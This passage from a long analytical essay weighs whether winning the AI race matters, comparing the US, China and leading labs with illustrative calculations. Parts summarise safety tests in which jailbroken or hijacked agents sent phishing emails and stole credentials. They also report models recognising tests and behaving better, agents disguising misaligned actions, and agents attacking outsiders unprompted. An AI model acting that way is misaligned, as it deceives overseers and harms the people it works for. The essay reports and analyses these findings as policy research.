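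Anthropic claims that a government could deploy new capabilities, such as automated targeting, finding software vulnerabilities and coordinating drone swarms, "in weeks, not years". This is believable for finding vulnerabilities, which requires only software, but for drone swarms only if the government already owns the drones. The Cipher Brief piece reports that the American military can take more than a year to certify a model, and argues that the decisive advantage may belong to the country that equips its forces fastest rather than the one that trains the best model.

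The same piece makes this argument about the economy, claiming that the gains go to the country that spreads AI through its industries first. By its figures, China accounts for 54% of the world's new industrial robots, and people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times. Neither number measures how much richer AI has made China, and many of the downloads were presumably abroad. But the two figures make it plausible that a country with the second-best model could get more out of AI than the country with the best one.

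In a 2026 interview, the Harvard economist Jason Furman agreed with Arbel and Tokson that the AI race has no finish line. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Who'll Win AI Race?* he compares the leading laboratories to makers of ever-faster cars. Going from 300 to 500 miles an hour would matter to hardly anyone except racing drivers, and most AI users may soon not need the best model. Furman makes an exception for cybersecurity and some advanced research, but this is a large exception because people who expect a decisive advantage care most about those uses. His comparison is therefore a stronger argument against the idea that the leader will capture the whole economy than against the idea that it will gain a decisive advantage.

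### Nuclear deterrence

A country that wanted to dominate China, Russia or the United States would also have to overcome their nuclear weapons. Iraq had none in 1991, so the Gulf War doesn't show that superior technology would be enough against a nuclear-armed country. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could locate the quietest submarines, send millions of tiny drones to sabotage missiles, and mass-produce interceptors to shoot down any that remained.

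The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He argues that AGI would have to make possible either a first strike that destroys practically all of an enemy's nuclear weapons, or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike has to find submarines, mobile launchers and buried stockpiles at the same time, and it depends on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse. If an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each of 200 launchers, independently of the others, its chance of destroying all of them would be only 13%, and one surviving launcher could destroy a city.

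This calculation assumes that launchers would be stopped independently, but an AI that disabled an enemy's command system would stop many at once. Fearon replies that governments can cut these systems off from outside networks more strictly than they do now. He adds that the disruption would be temporary, so the attacker would also have to launch a physical attack, such as a missile strike, or overthrow the government. A country facing missile defence can use decoys or smuggle bombs into the enemy's cities in advance. Fearon accepts that an AI capable of controlling minds would defeat all these measures, but he sees no point in planning around unlimited powers.

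Fearon's best evidence is North Korea, which has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet is quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear weapons. Such weapons would also deter a country that AI had made immensely rich. Fearon compares conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. He compares conflict since then to an auction, where the side that cares more can bid higher by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war.

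This is a strong argument that a leader in AI could not conquer nuclear powers, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Fearon acknowledges that AGI could make armies better at taking territory from countries without them. It could also help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A leader in AI might therefore dominate much of the world without being able to conquer its main rival. That would fall short of Bostrom's definition, but it could still leave places like Taiwan open to conquest.

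An intelligence explosion might produce a lead large enough to overcome these obstacles, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that such rapid progress would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case neither side would have the advantage. In the formula for the value of being first, this means m_A is likely to be highest in the circumstances where A's victory matters most.

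### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, but this lead brought it neither domination nor an agreement on its terms. In those four years the Soviet government tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin and continued its own bomb programme. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control, also failed. A commenter on Grace's summary says the Soviet Union refused the plan because the communist countries did not have enough votes in the United Nations.

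The United States might have turned its early nuclear monopoly into lasting power if it had been more ruthless, though commenters disagree about this. One thinks America could have achieved world domination by attacking Soviet cities and then rapidly producing more bombs. Another answers that the Soviet Union had good air defences and had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Both views are guesses, but they show the difference between having an advantage and using it. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to be more willing than a human group to use its advantage. One reader attributes this difference to human risk aversion, since a government offered an even chance of supremacy or destruction would probably decline.

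A lead in AI differs from the American nuclear monopoly of the 1940s in several ways, some of which suggest that the AI lead would be more powerful. AI may help design its successors, which atomic bombs could not do. Fully exploiting the nuclear monopoly would also have meant killing enormous numbers of people, while a leader in AI could gain wealth and influence without attacking anyone. American restraint in the 1940s is therefore not a good reason to expect the leader in AI to hold back.

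Other differences make an AI lead look weaker. China has nuclear weapons to deter an attack, which the Soviet Union lacked during the American monopoly. Soviet spies obtained American bomb designs, but Soviet engineers still had to build reactors and produce plutonium. A country that stole an advanced AI model could run it on chips it already owned.

We also know only how one government used the monopoly. Stalin might have used a four-year monopoly quite differently, and if so, it mattered a great deal who had the bomb first, even though the lead was temporary. That gives the outcome claim some support, but the support depends entirely on the difference between the two governments.

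### If the edge is temporary

The worked example assumed that the winner's values shape the future, so a controlled win by A is worth 0.9 and one by B is worth 0.5. This variant assumes that the winner's values do so only with some probability, and that otherwise the rival catches up and the outcome is worth 0.7 whoever was first. The other numbers are unchanged.

| Chance that being first brings lasting power | Advantage of A's win over B's, without racing | Expected value without racing | Expected value with racing | Most added danger that racing could justify |
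|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.32 | 0.592 | 0.574 | 7.8 points |
| 50% | 0.16 | 0.576 | 0.532 | 4.2 points |
| 0% | 0 | 0.560 | 0.490 | none |

If being first is half as likely to bring lasting power, it matters half as much who gets there first, and the extra danger worth accepting to help a preferred developer or state win falls by nearly half. The danger of losing control of the AI does not shrink in the same way, because that loss could be permanent even if the winner's lead would have been temporary.

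Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion from a country's own point of view. To reflect their doubts about a decisive advantage, they lower the payoff to a country that races alone from 4 to 3, the same as if neither side raced. They say racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, which is strictly correct, but on their numbers it still never does worse than holding back, and it does better if the other side races. The smaller prize removes much of the reason to race but gives no reason to hold back. Their case for holding back relies instead on the danger and on how one country's racing affects the other's choice.

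They also observe that losing would be much less frightening without a decisive advantage, since the winner could not dominate all the other countries together and the losers might catch up. A government could then accept being second in most things, but it would still have reason to worry about particular attacks that a rival could carry out during a brief lead, such as disabling Taiwan's defence. Besides being first, it could guard against such attacks with backup communications and missile launchers that are harder to find. Fearon points out that the United States and its partners could build both with the technology they already have.

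## Whether one state would be a better winner than another

Even a brief lead matters if one government would use it much worse than another. In practice the comparison is between the United States and China, the only two countries with well-funded companies near the frontier. It has the same two parts as the formula: how likely each side is to lose control of the AI it builds, and what its government would do with AI it did control. Tests of models give some evidence about safety, but predictions about how governments would use power have to rely on their past behavior.

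### The case for democracies first

A ruler who wants to spy on millions of people or fire on a crowd needs other people to do it, and some of them refuse. Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI could remove this limit on dictatorship. A government could use AI to read all electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with it, including people who have never said so. Armed drones could follow every citizen, and AI companions could shape people's opinions over years. People without powerful AI of their own would find such a government very hard to overthrow.

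Amodei puts China first on his list of dangerous actors because it combines strong AI companies, an autocratic government and an existing surveillance state. Anthropic adds that the harm would spread abroad, and says Chinese exports of surveillance technology already help autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent. It also expects the leading country's influence over rules and norms to affect whether the technology is safe and whose interests it serves.

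The military part of the argument is that governments can put new AI capabilities into use within weeks. According to Anthropic, China's armed forces already buy commercial AI, including models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that coordinate swarms of uncrewed vehicles. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines.

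Amodei proposes relying on a coalition of democracies rather than on the United States alone. Its members would share chips, defend one another and reject AI-powered repression. Less democratic countries could join once they met its standards, and ideally every country eventually would. His argument doesn't require democracies to be especially virtuous. It rests on a modest claim that is hard to deny, which is that a government answerable to courts and voters is less likely to build a permanent police state than one that already censors and spies on its people.

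The argument about enforcers has a gap, however. The CCP needs powerful AI to automate repression at home, but it doesn't need to get it before the United States. Even in Anthropic's good scenario for 2028, China gets capabilities like those of the newest American models in 2029 or 2030. Amodei sees the problem and warns that the world could split into autocratic blocs, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, each repressing its own people and none able to conquer the others. He hopes that a dominant coalition could contain autocracies and limit their abuses, partly by using intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade" them from within. But he doesn't explain how this would protect people in Xinjiang from a nuclear-armed government.

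The loss of human enforcers is therefore a strong reason to worry about the CCP having powerful AI at all, and supports Amodei's case for refusing to sell it chips. It is a weaker reason to care who gets powerful AI first. The arguments about norms and military power depend more on who is first, though the argument about norms is easy to overstate. The European Union, for example, passed the most comprehensive AI law of any large economy without having a company at the frontier.

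### What the safety tests found

Amodei's claim that American companies are more careful than Chinese ones needs its own evidence. The best-known figures come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 30 September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks.

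NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports tests using a common jailbreak, a prompt meant to bypass a model's safety training. With it, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those based on American frontier models to follow the attacker's instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

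The tester was not neutral. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and promised that his department would ensure continued American leadership. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI also ran the DeepSeek models on its own machines instead of using the company's service. That is a sensible way to test models that criminals can download, but the results don't cover any extra filters on DeepSeek's service. Still, neither point comes close to explaining a gap between 94% and 8%.

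By the summer of 2026, CAISI's own results were more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model that the Beijing company released in June. The testers made 30 openly malicious requests, such as for help with sabotage, and repeated them with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests with or without the jailbreaks, which tended to make its answers less detailed. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked, but automated attacks tailored to the model did, and they took fewer attempts than against the closed American models.

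GLM-5.2 was less likely to refuse requests that did not look malicious. CAISI gave it ten tasks that required building working attacks on a browser component with known flaws, and it refused none of them. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

Another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, followed in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The study can't show whether American models would have refused, because the testers had switched off those models' outer layer of safeguards to measure their full abilities. Tested this way, the American models were much better at carrying out attacks.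 In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, the best ones completed 28.5 steps on average and Kimi K3 completed 17.

So a Chinese model with weak safeguards may currently be less dangerous than an American model would be if someone bypassed its safeguards. But this matters little when judging the outcome claim, which is about a world where the Chinese model is the stronger one.

These results suggest that the 2025 gap partly reflected one company's models at that time. Safeguards can change quickly. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models, released six months apart, one of which took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other for certain requests. The institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, whatever its origin.

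A more lasting difference is that Chinese companies often release their strongest models as open weights. Once the weights are public, anyone can remove the model's safety training, and the developer can't withdraw them. But companies in either country can choose whether to do this. OpenAI's gpt-oss, one of the American models in the 2025 comparison, is open-weight, and Anthropic itself thinks Chinese laboratories are starting to keep their best models private.

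Chinese companies have also become more cautious about releases. In August 2026 Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is a short delay before an irreversible release. In October *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, reported new limits on offensive cyber use of Kimi and a new safety department at ByteDance.

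### What the companies publish

Anthropic says that as of 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results, and that none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, and its figures leave out any tests they ran but did not publish. A source told the South China Morning Post that DeepSeek had run internal tests for severe risks without announcing them (*DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks', source says*, 2025). Outsiders cannot tell whether those tests were any good or what DeepSeek did about the results.

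At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks for their most powerful models. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese signatories had kept their commitments, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. It also credits the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab with publishing a detailed framework for managing severe risks, along with test results.

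A Chinese government research institute, CAICT, tested 15 models from three Chinese companies in July 2025. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* says that the institute's tests have found high risks but that most published results are anonymous. So Chinese officials may know which companies are careless while the public does not. American companies are therefore ahead on publication, which is an advantage because other people can find mistakes in published work.

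### Whether misuse tests reveal anything about loss of control

A model that writes malware for anyone who asks is dangerous, but the danger is misuse rather than loss of control, because the model is following a person's instructions. A perfectly obedient model would comply with every malicious request, and so score worse than R1-0528 on that test, while posing little risk of escaping its users' control.

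The misuse tests are still slightly relevant, because a developer that can't make its model keep to simple rules under pressure will probably struggle with harder ones. Hijacking tests are closer to the problem because the agent abandons its user's task, though it does so on another person's orders.

Concordia AI scores misuse and loss-of-control risks separately. *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* describes how it tracks cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. If one can improve without the other, a country's lead in preventing misuse doesn't show that it also leads in preventing loss of control.

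Another problem with direct tests for loss of control is that some models can tell when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports this about Chinese models, but Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus had the highest score for recognising tests, at nearly 80%. Clement Neo, whose company Neo Research reported the score, says that Western laboratories have invested heavily in research on this kind of risk while Chinese ones have concentrated on capabilities. That difference favours the Americans, but Claude's score means that passing a safety test is weaker evidence of safety for Claude than for a model that can't recognise the test.

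Outside the laboratory, the best-documented cases of AI agents attacking outsiders without instructions come from American companies. This may be only because those companies have the most capable agents and disclose more. Chinese researchers find similar tendencies. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes a wave of Chinese studies in which agents put finishing a task ahead of safety or disguise misaligned actions as legitimate ones.

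The evidence supports an American advantage in preventing misuse, though a smaller one in 2026 than the 2025 figures suggested. It doesn't show which country would be more likely to lose control of advanced AI.

### Whether either government would make its companies be careful

A company's habits matter less if its government can make it stop. The Chinese state has more direct power over its companies than Washington has over American ones, and its leaders now talk about the risk of losing control of AI. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping specifically mentioned that risk for the first time on record, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, a discussion published by a Stanford University project. But one contributor doubts that Xi means what AI safety researchers mean by alignment.

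Official documents have moved in the same direction. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, found in a 2025 analysis that the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework contained much more on catastrophic risks and open-source models than the first. It also described China as trying to make frontier AI safer without heavy-handed regulation, so the state isn't using all its power. A third version of the framework followed in September 2026. That month, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control.

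Foreign readers can easily misjudge Chinese documents on AI safety, because in China the safety of AI includes the political security of the Party. A rule that forces companies to test their models may require them to check for criticism of the government. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports talks between scientists and officials on catastrophic risks, but warns that parts of the Chinese approach are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies".

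American safety rules are also weak. In 2026 Amodei was still asking Congress for mandatory outside testing and government power to block dangerous models. Competition with China is one of the main arguments against such rules. In an essay opposing AI safety regulation, quoted in Transformer, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese domination "the single greatest risk of AI". If such arguments prevail, the United States will lose some of the caution that is supposed to make it the safer winner.

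### What each government would do with the power

The evidence about the CCP's conduct at home is much stronger than the evidence about loss of control. In Xinjiang, state security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to repress the Uyghurs and other minorities. *Digital Rights Report July 2026*, from the advocacy group Human Rights in China, describes how political requirements have become part of the technical standards for Chinese AI. When Amodei predicts that the CCP would use better AI for more repression, he is only extrapolating from what it already does.

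Its effect on foreigners is less certain. In a test of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, CAISI found heavy censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic. This suggests that the Chinese government cares mainly about what its own citizens read. But NIST found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did, so some of the political content also reaches foreign users.

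China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, but that tells us little about whether it would show restraint with a decisive advantage, because for most of that time it had no means of dominating distant countries. It also claims Taiwan and refuses to rule out taking it by force.

China's conduct as a winner might also depend on how others had treated it. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a forum post, criticises Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another. It argues that he helps to create the danger he fears by emphasising hostility to China. This is mainly an objection to racing, but it also affects whether one state would be a better winner than another, since a Chinese government that won after years of American attempts to hold it back would have more reason to make sure America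 could never do so again.

The most obvious objection to an American win is that American institutions may weaken. Amodei ranks democracies with strong AI second, after the CCP, among the actors he fears, and acknowledges that safeguards are eroding in some of them. Existing law also has gaps. He thinks the US government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the constitution. Until recently nobody could have sorted through the recordings, but AI could use them to map the loyalties of most citizens. American agencies can also buy personal data from private companies and analyse it in bulk.

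Soldiers and officials who refuse unlawful orders protect democracies as well as limiting dictatorships, and an obedient army of drones would remove that protection in the United States as well as in China. The argument about human enforcers, used to support the case for democracies going first, therefore also implies a danger of power grabs inside democracies. The United States still starts with courts, elections and a free press that China lacks, so this danger is a reason to expect a smaller difference between the two winners, but still some difference.

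### People who live in neither country

Nearly four in five people live outside both the United States and China, so the outcome claim depends heavily on how the winner would treat foreigners. Elections protect foreigners less than they protect citizens, because voters can remove a government that abuses them but have often tolerated the abuse of people elsewhere. Britain ruled India while it was extending the vote at home, and the United States helped to overthrow elected governments in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954.

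Democracies have also used dominance well. After 1945 the United States helped to rebuild West Germany and Japan as democracies, while the Soviet Union imposed communist governments on Eastern Europe. The comparison favours the democracy, but Guatemalans had good reason to view American power differently from West Germans. The effect of an AI lead on a third country may also depend on whether the winner considers that country an ally.

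Amodei's coalition is meant to give other countries a reason to welcome a democratic win. Members would share in the economic benefits of AI and keep full authority over their own affairs. But he also wants to make staying outside "less and less attractive" and to deny outsiders the supplies needed to build AI. A government that rejected both superpowers would therefore face considerable pressure. Anthropic also wants to lock in American infrastructure abroad, which gives such a government another reason to worry about depending on one supplier.

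Some of these countries may prefer Chinese technology for practical reasons. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, according to NIST. In its bad scenario for 2028, Anthropic expects cheap Chinese models to do particularly well in poorer countries, partly because customers can run them in their own data centres. A foreign government can't easily switch off an open-weight model, so the model can offer a country some independence even if it comes from an autocracy. But China might stop giving its best models away if it were far ahead.

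Chinese officials often present their own position as the one that serves the rest of the world. At Davos in early 2025, one of the country's seven most senior officials warned against unrestrained competition in AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). A Chinese researcher and a researcher based in Britain later led a report for the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organises, with about 40 contributors from various countries. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, the report criticises joint safety tests of frontier models for involving only a few countries and proposes a system centred on the United Nations.

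The complaint is fair, since only two governments carried out the study of Kimi K3. But a Chinese proposal for shared governance is weak evidence of how China would behave if it no longer needed to share. The same is true of American promises, and a third country might reasonably prefer that neither side gain enough of a lead to test them.

### If the governments change or nobody is in control

The comparison so far assumes that the winner's form of government will survive. Amodei suggests that China's might not, because AI could make autocracy unacceptable, as the Industrial Revolution made feudalism unworkable. This hope depends on people refusing to tolerate autocracy, but his own account of automated repression explains why their refusal might not matter.

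The formula can allow for changes of government. The worked example valued a controlled American win at 0.9 and a controlled Chinese win at 0.5. If those values depend on whether the winner is a democracy or an autocracy, rather than on which country it is, the advantage of an American win is 0.4(q − r) before allowing for loss of control. Here q is the chance that the United States is still a democracy when it uses its power, and r is the chance that China has become one when it uses its power. If q is 80% and r is 10%, the advantage falls from 0.4 to 0.28.

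The chance of losing control reduces the advantage further. The table uses the same chance for both countries, and its numbers are again invented.

| Chance of losing control, whoever wins | Advantage of an American win if both governments keep their present form | Advantage if q is 80% and r is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.224 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.140 |
| 90% | 0.04 | 0.028 |

If the risk of AI escaping human control is 90%, who wins hardly matters, because the most likely result is that neither government gets what it wants. So people who agree about China may still disagree about how important it is to beat it, because they disagree about alignment. Amodei considers misalignment a real risk but rejects the view that theory alone shows it to be inevitable or even probable, so he can consistently care a great deal about who wins. Someone who expects AI to escape human control under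 any government can't give the same reason for preferring an American victory, even if they share his opinion of the CCP.

Such a person could still prefer one country for being more careful. If both sides have a 90% risk of losing control and the present governments stay in place, an American win is worth 0.09 and a Chinese one 0.05. If American developers could lower their own risk to 80%, an American win would be worth 0.18. That gain of 0.09 is more than twice the 0.04 difference that comes from the governments' values. The higher the risk of losing control, the more the choice between the countries depends on how safely each would build, which the misuse tests don't measure.

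## Whether one developer would be a better winner than another

Two companies in the same country answer to the same courts and voters, so the case for preferring one depends mainly on how safely each would build advanced AI. With the worked example's figures, a company that halved a 50% chance of losing control would improve the outcome by slightly more than the difference between an American and a Chinese win at that level of risk. If the chance were 20%, halving it would improve the outcome by less than a third of the difference between an American and a Chinese win at that lower risk.

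### The case for a careful company at the frontier

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* that a moderately competitive company could help if it were much more worried about alignment than its rivals. Its income could pay for safety research, and its staff could gain experience that would later give them influence in government or at other companies. Competitors could copy practices it had shown to work, such as ways of protecting model weights. If it got several months ahead, it could use its AI to do a great deal of alignment research.

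Karnofsky thinks it might be fairly easy to align the first AI systems of roughly human ability, in which case small improvements could determine whether a developer succeeds. For example, a developer could leave a model few opportunities during training to score well by deceiving its supervisors. This takes effort and attention more than a scientific breakthrough, so a more attentive developer would have better odds of aligning its systems even if nobody fully solved alignment.

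How much better a careful developer would be than a careless one depends on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. *Core views on AI safety* (Anthropic, 2023) describes three scenarios, in which existing techniques are largely sufficient, safety takes a substantial effort, or safety is essentially impossible. Both developers would keep control of their AI in the first scenario and lose it in the last, so care during development makes a difference only in the middle one. If the three scenarios were equally likely, and the careless developer had a 60% chance of losing control in the middle scenario and the careful one 30% (all invented figures), their overall risks would be about 53% and 43%. In the last scenario, a careful developer is better only if it recognizes the situation, stops, and persuades others to stop. Anthropic says that its role in that scenario would be to sound the alarm,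 and that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot.

Anthropic argues that safety research needs the strongest models, partly because it expects some of the most serious problems to appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods also work only on large models, including Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles. Researchers need to see how these methods change as models grow. Anthropic also expects that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models could prove it. *The Checklist*, an essay by the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, calls staying close to the frontier "perhaps our top priority" in the current phase, subject to safety constraints.

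OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* reports that the company's best safety work has come from its most capable models. That is a reason to be near the front, but it doesn't favour any particular company.

Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, explained to the podcast host Robert Wiblin how a "race to the top" might work. A company at the frontier can develop cheap safety measures that others adopt, attract recruits who want to work somewhere responsible, and publish what it learns about the risks. He compares this to the campaign for cage-free eggs, in which a handful of protesters could often get a company to make a pledge. He estimates adherence to those pledges at about 50%, perhaps more. The campaign worked because the change was cheap for the companies, so a race to the top should spread cheap precautions much better than expensive ones, such as delaying a profitable model.

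There is some evidence that developers imitate each other's safety policies. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for more capable models, in September 2023. By 2025 OpenAI and Meta had promised to stop development in some circumstances. But governments had also been asking for such policies, notably at the Seoul summit in 2024, so Anthropic's example can't be the only reason for these promises.

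Karnofsky discloses that he has a large financial interest in Anthropic because his wife is its president. His 2023 argument also relied partly on the view that a careful company need hardly speed up AI, because it could avoid releasing anything more advanced than its rivals had. Anthropic no longer meets that condition, since its models were among the strongest on sale by 2026.

### What the founders believed about themselves

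OpenAI's founders used a similar argument against Google. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a May 2015 email in which Sam Altman told Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it to empower individuals. He proposed that he, Musk and three others decide what "the good of the world" required when this wasn't obvious.

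Musk was particularly worried about DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and its head, Demis Hassabis. In February 2016 he wrote that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017, during negotiations over turning OpenAI into a business, Musk's co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told him that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They pointed out that the founders had wanted to prevent Hassabis from creating an AGI dictatorship, and said it made no sense to let Musk create one.

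In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman asked Altman whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it related to his political goals. They also admitted that the prospect of making money within a few years had influenced their own decisions. The parties to the lawsuit had reasons to choose which emails to release, so the collection is not a complete record. But people have less reason to make their motives look good when writing privately to their partners than when writing for the public.

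Anthropic's founders led the work on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, before leaving to start their company in 2021. Anthropic says that a major reason it exists is that safety research at the frontier needs an institution that can work with large models and is willing to prioritize safety. The founders would have had little reason to start one if they had thought OpenAI already fit that description. Leaving a developer over safety is a familiar enough pattern that an April Fools' post, *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic*, proposed that Anthropic's worried staff leave and start a safer company.

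The repetition shows that a founder's confidence is weak evidence, since founders tend to have it whether or not it is justified. Suppose half of all founders are more careful than their rivals, and that 95% of those founders believe they are, as do 85% of the others. Learning that a founder believes this should then raise one's estimate that it is true only from 50% to about 53%. The founders may still have been right, since OpenAI could be safer than Google and Anthropic safer than OpenAI.

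The emails also suggest that trust between people who knew each other well could collapse within a couple of years. A leader's good intentions today are therefore a poor guide to who will control the company, and on what terms, when it builds advanced AI. Companies also change their stated purposes. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured into a for-profit company. OpenAI can now be held to one fewer promise, though the change doesn't prove that it became less careful.

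### What better evidence would look like

Karnofsky argues that AI companies are hard to judge mainly because, until AI is dangerous enough to threaten human survival, a company can always say that it has to move fast and raise money now to stay relevant and do good later. A careful company and a careless one may both say this, and may behave alike until the difference matters. He concludes that outsiders have no failsafe way to decide whom to trust, although he thinks the conventional opinion about which companies are better is neither worthless nor wildly wrong.

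Good evidence of a difference between developers would be behaviour that requires a company to sacrifice something, that outsiders can check, and that continues when competitors are gaining. A careless company can copy anything that requires little sacrifice. In January 2016, when OpenAI was promoting open research, Sutskever told Musk and the others that it would be fine to stop sharing the science later. He thought sharing everything was right for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. The public could easily have thought OpenAI was committed to sharing its research permanently.

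Developers also lose fairly little by speaking frankly about danger. A commenter on *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* notes that Amodei publicly put the chance of his technology ending civilization at around 25%, and that Anthropic did not visibly lose business as a result. Such candour is useful to the public, but it doesn't show that a company would give up revenue to reduce the risk.

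Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became famous, so the delay was probably expensive for Anthropic. The company began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed, and later competed to have the best model on the market. Outsiders can verify when Claude was released, but they have to take Anthropic's word for the reason it waited. The decision is decent evidence about Anthropic in 2022, when it was a small company with few customers.

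Another example is Anthropic's refusal of demands from the Pentagon in early 2026. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* reports, citing Axios, that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days, so turning down such a powerful customer may have been less costly than it looks. The refusal suggests that the company will turn down some business on principle, but it is weaker evidence about whether Anthropic would hold back a model it might not be able to control.

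### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its Charter, a statement of principles published in 2018, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI was concerned that a competitive race late in development might leave no time for adequate safety precautions. It also said it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build safe and beneficial AGI.

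This promise tests whether a developer cares about the outcome or only about winning. If a rival would be just as good a winner, the world gains nothing when a company improves its own chances, so any danger that competition adds is a pure loss. A company that cared only about the outcome would therefore be glad to help such a rival, while one that wanted to win for its own sake would keep finding reasons why no rival was good enough.

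The Charter's promise to assist a rival is weak because OpenAI decides whether the rival qualifies. Nobody can observe a company's chance of building AGI within two years, and the Charter names no outside judge. To apply the clause to Anthropic today, OpenAI would have to say whether it considers its closest competitor safety-conscious and how near to AGI it thinks that competitor is. Although assisting a rival would be a large sacrifice, OpenAI gives up very little by promising to do so as long as it can decide that the time has not come.

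In 2023 OpenAI still cited the clause as part of a structure meant to keep its incentives aligned with a good outcome. The clause is missing from the newer principles Altman (2026) set out in April in *Our principles*. He writes only that OpenAI expects periods when it will have to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. In *Their principles*, caput calls the missing passage the "merge clause" and counts two mentions of AGI in the new document, compared with 12 in the Charter.

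OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June 2026, so it hasn't clearly withdrawn the promise. Altman's newer wording is broader in that it includes governments and doesn't require OpenAI to judge a rival's values. But collaborating on safety problems is much easier than giving up the chance to be first. Altman also promised to be transparent about when, how and why the company's principles change, and a simple way to keep that promise would be to explain whether the clause still applies.

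### Pledges about computing power and pauses

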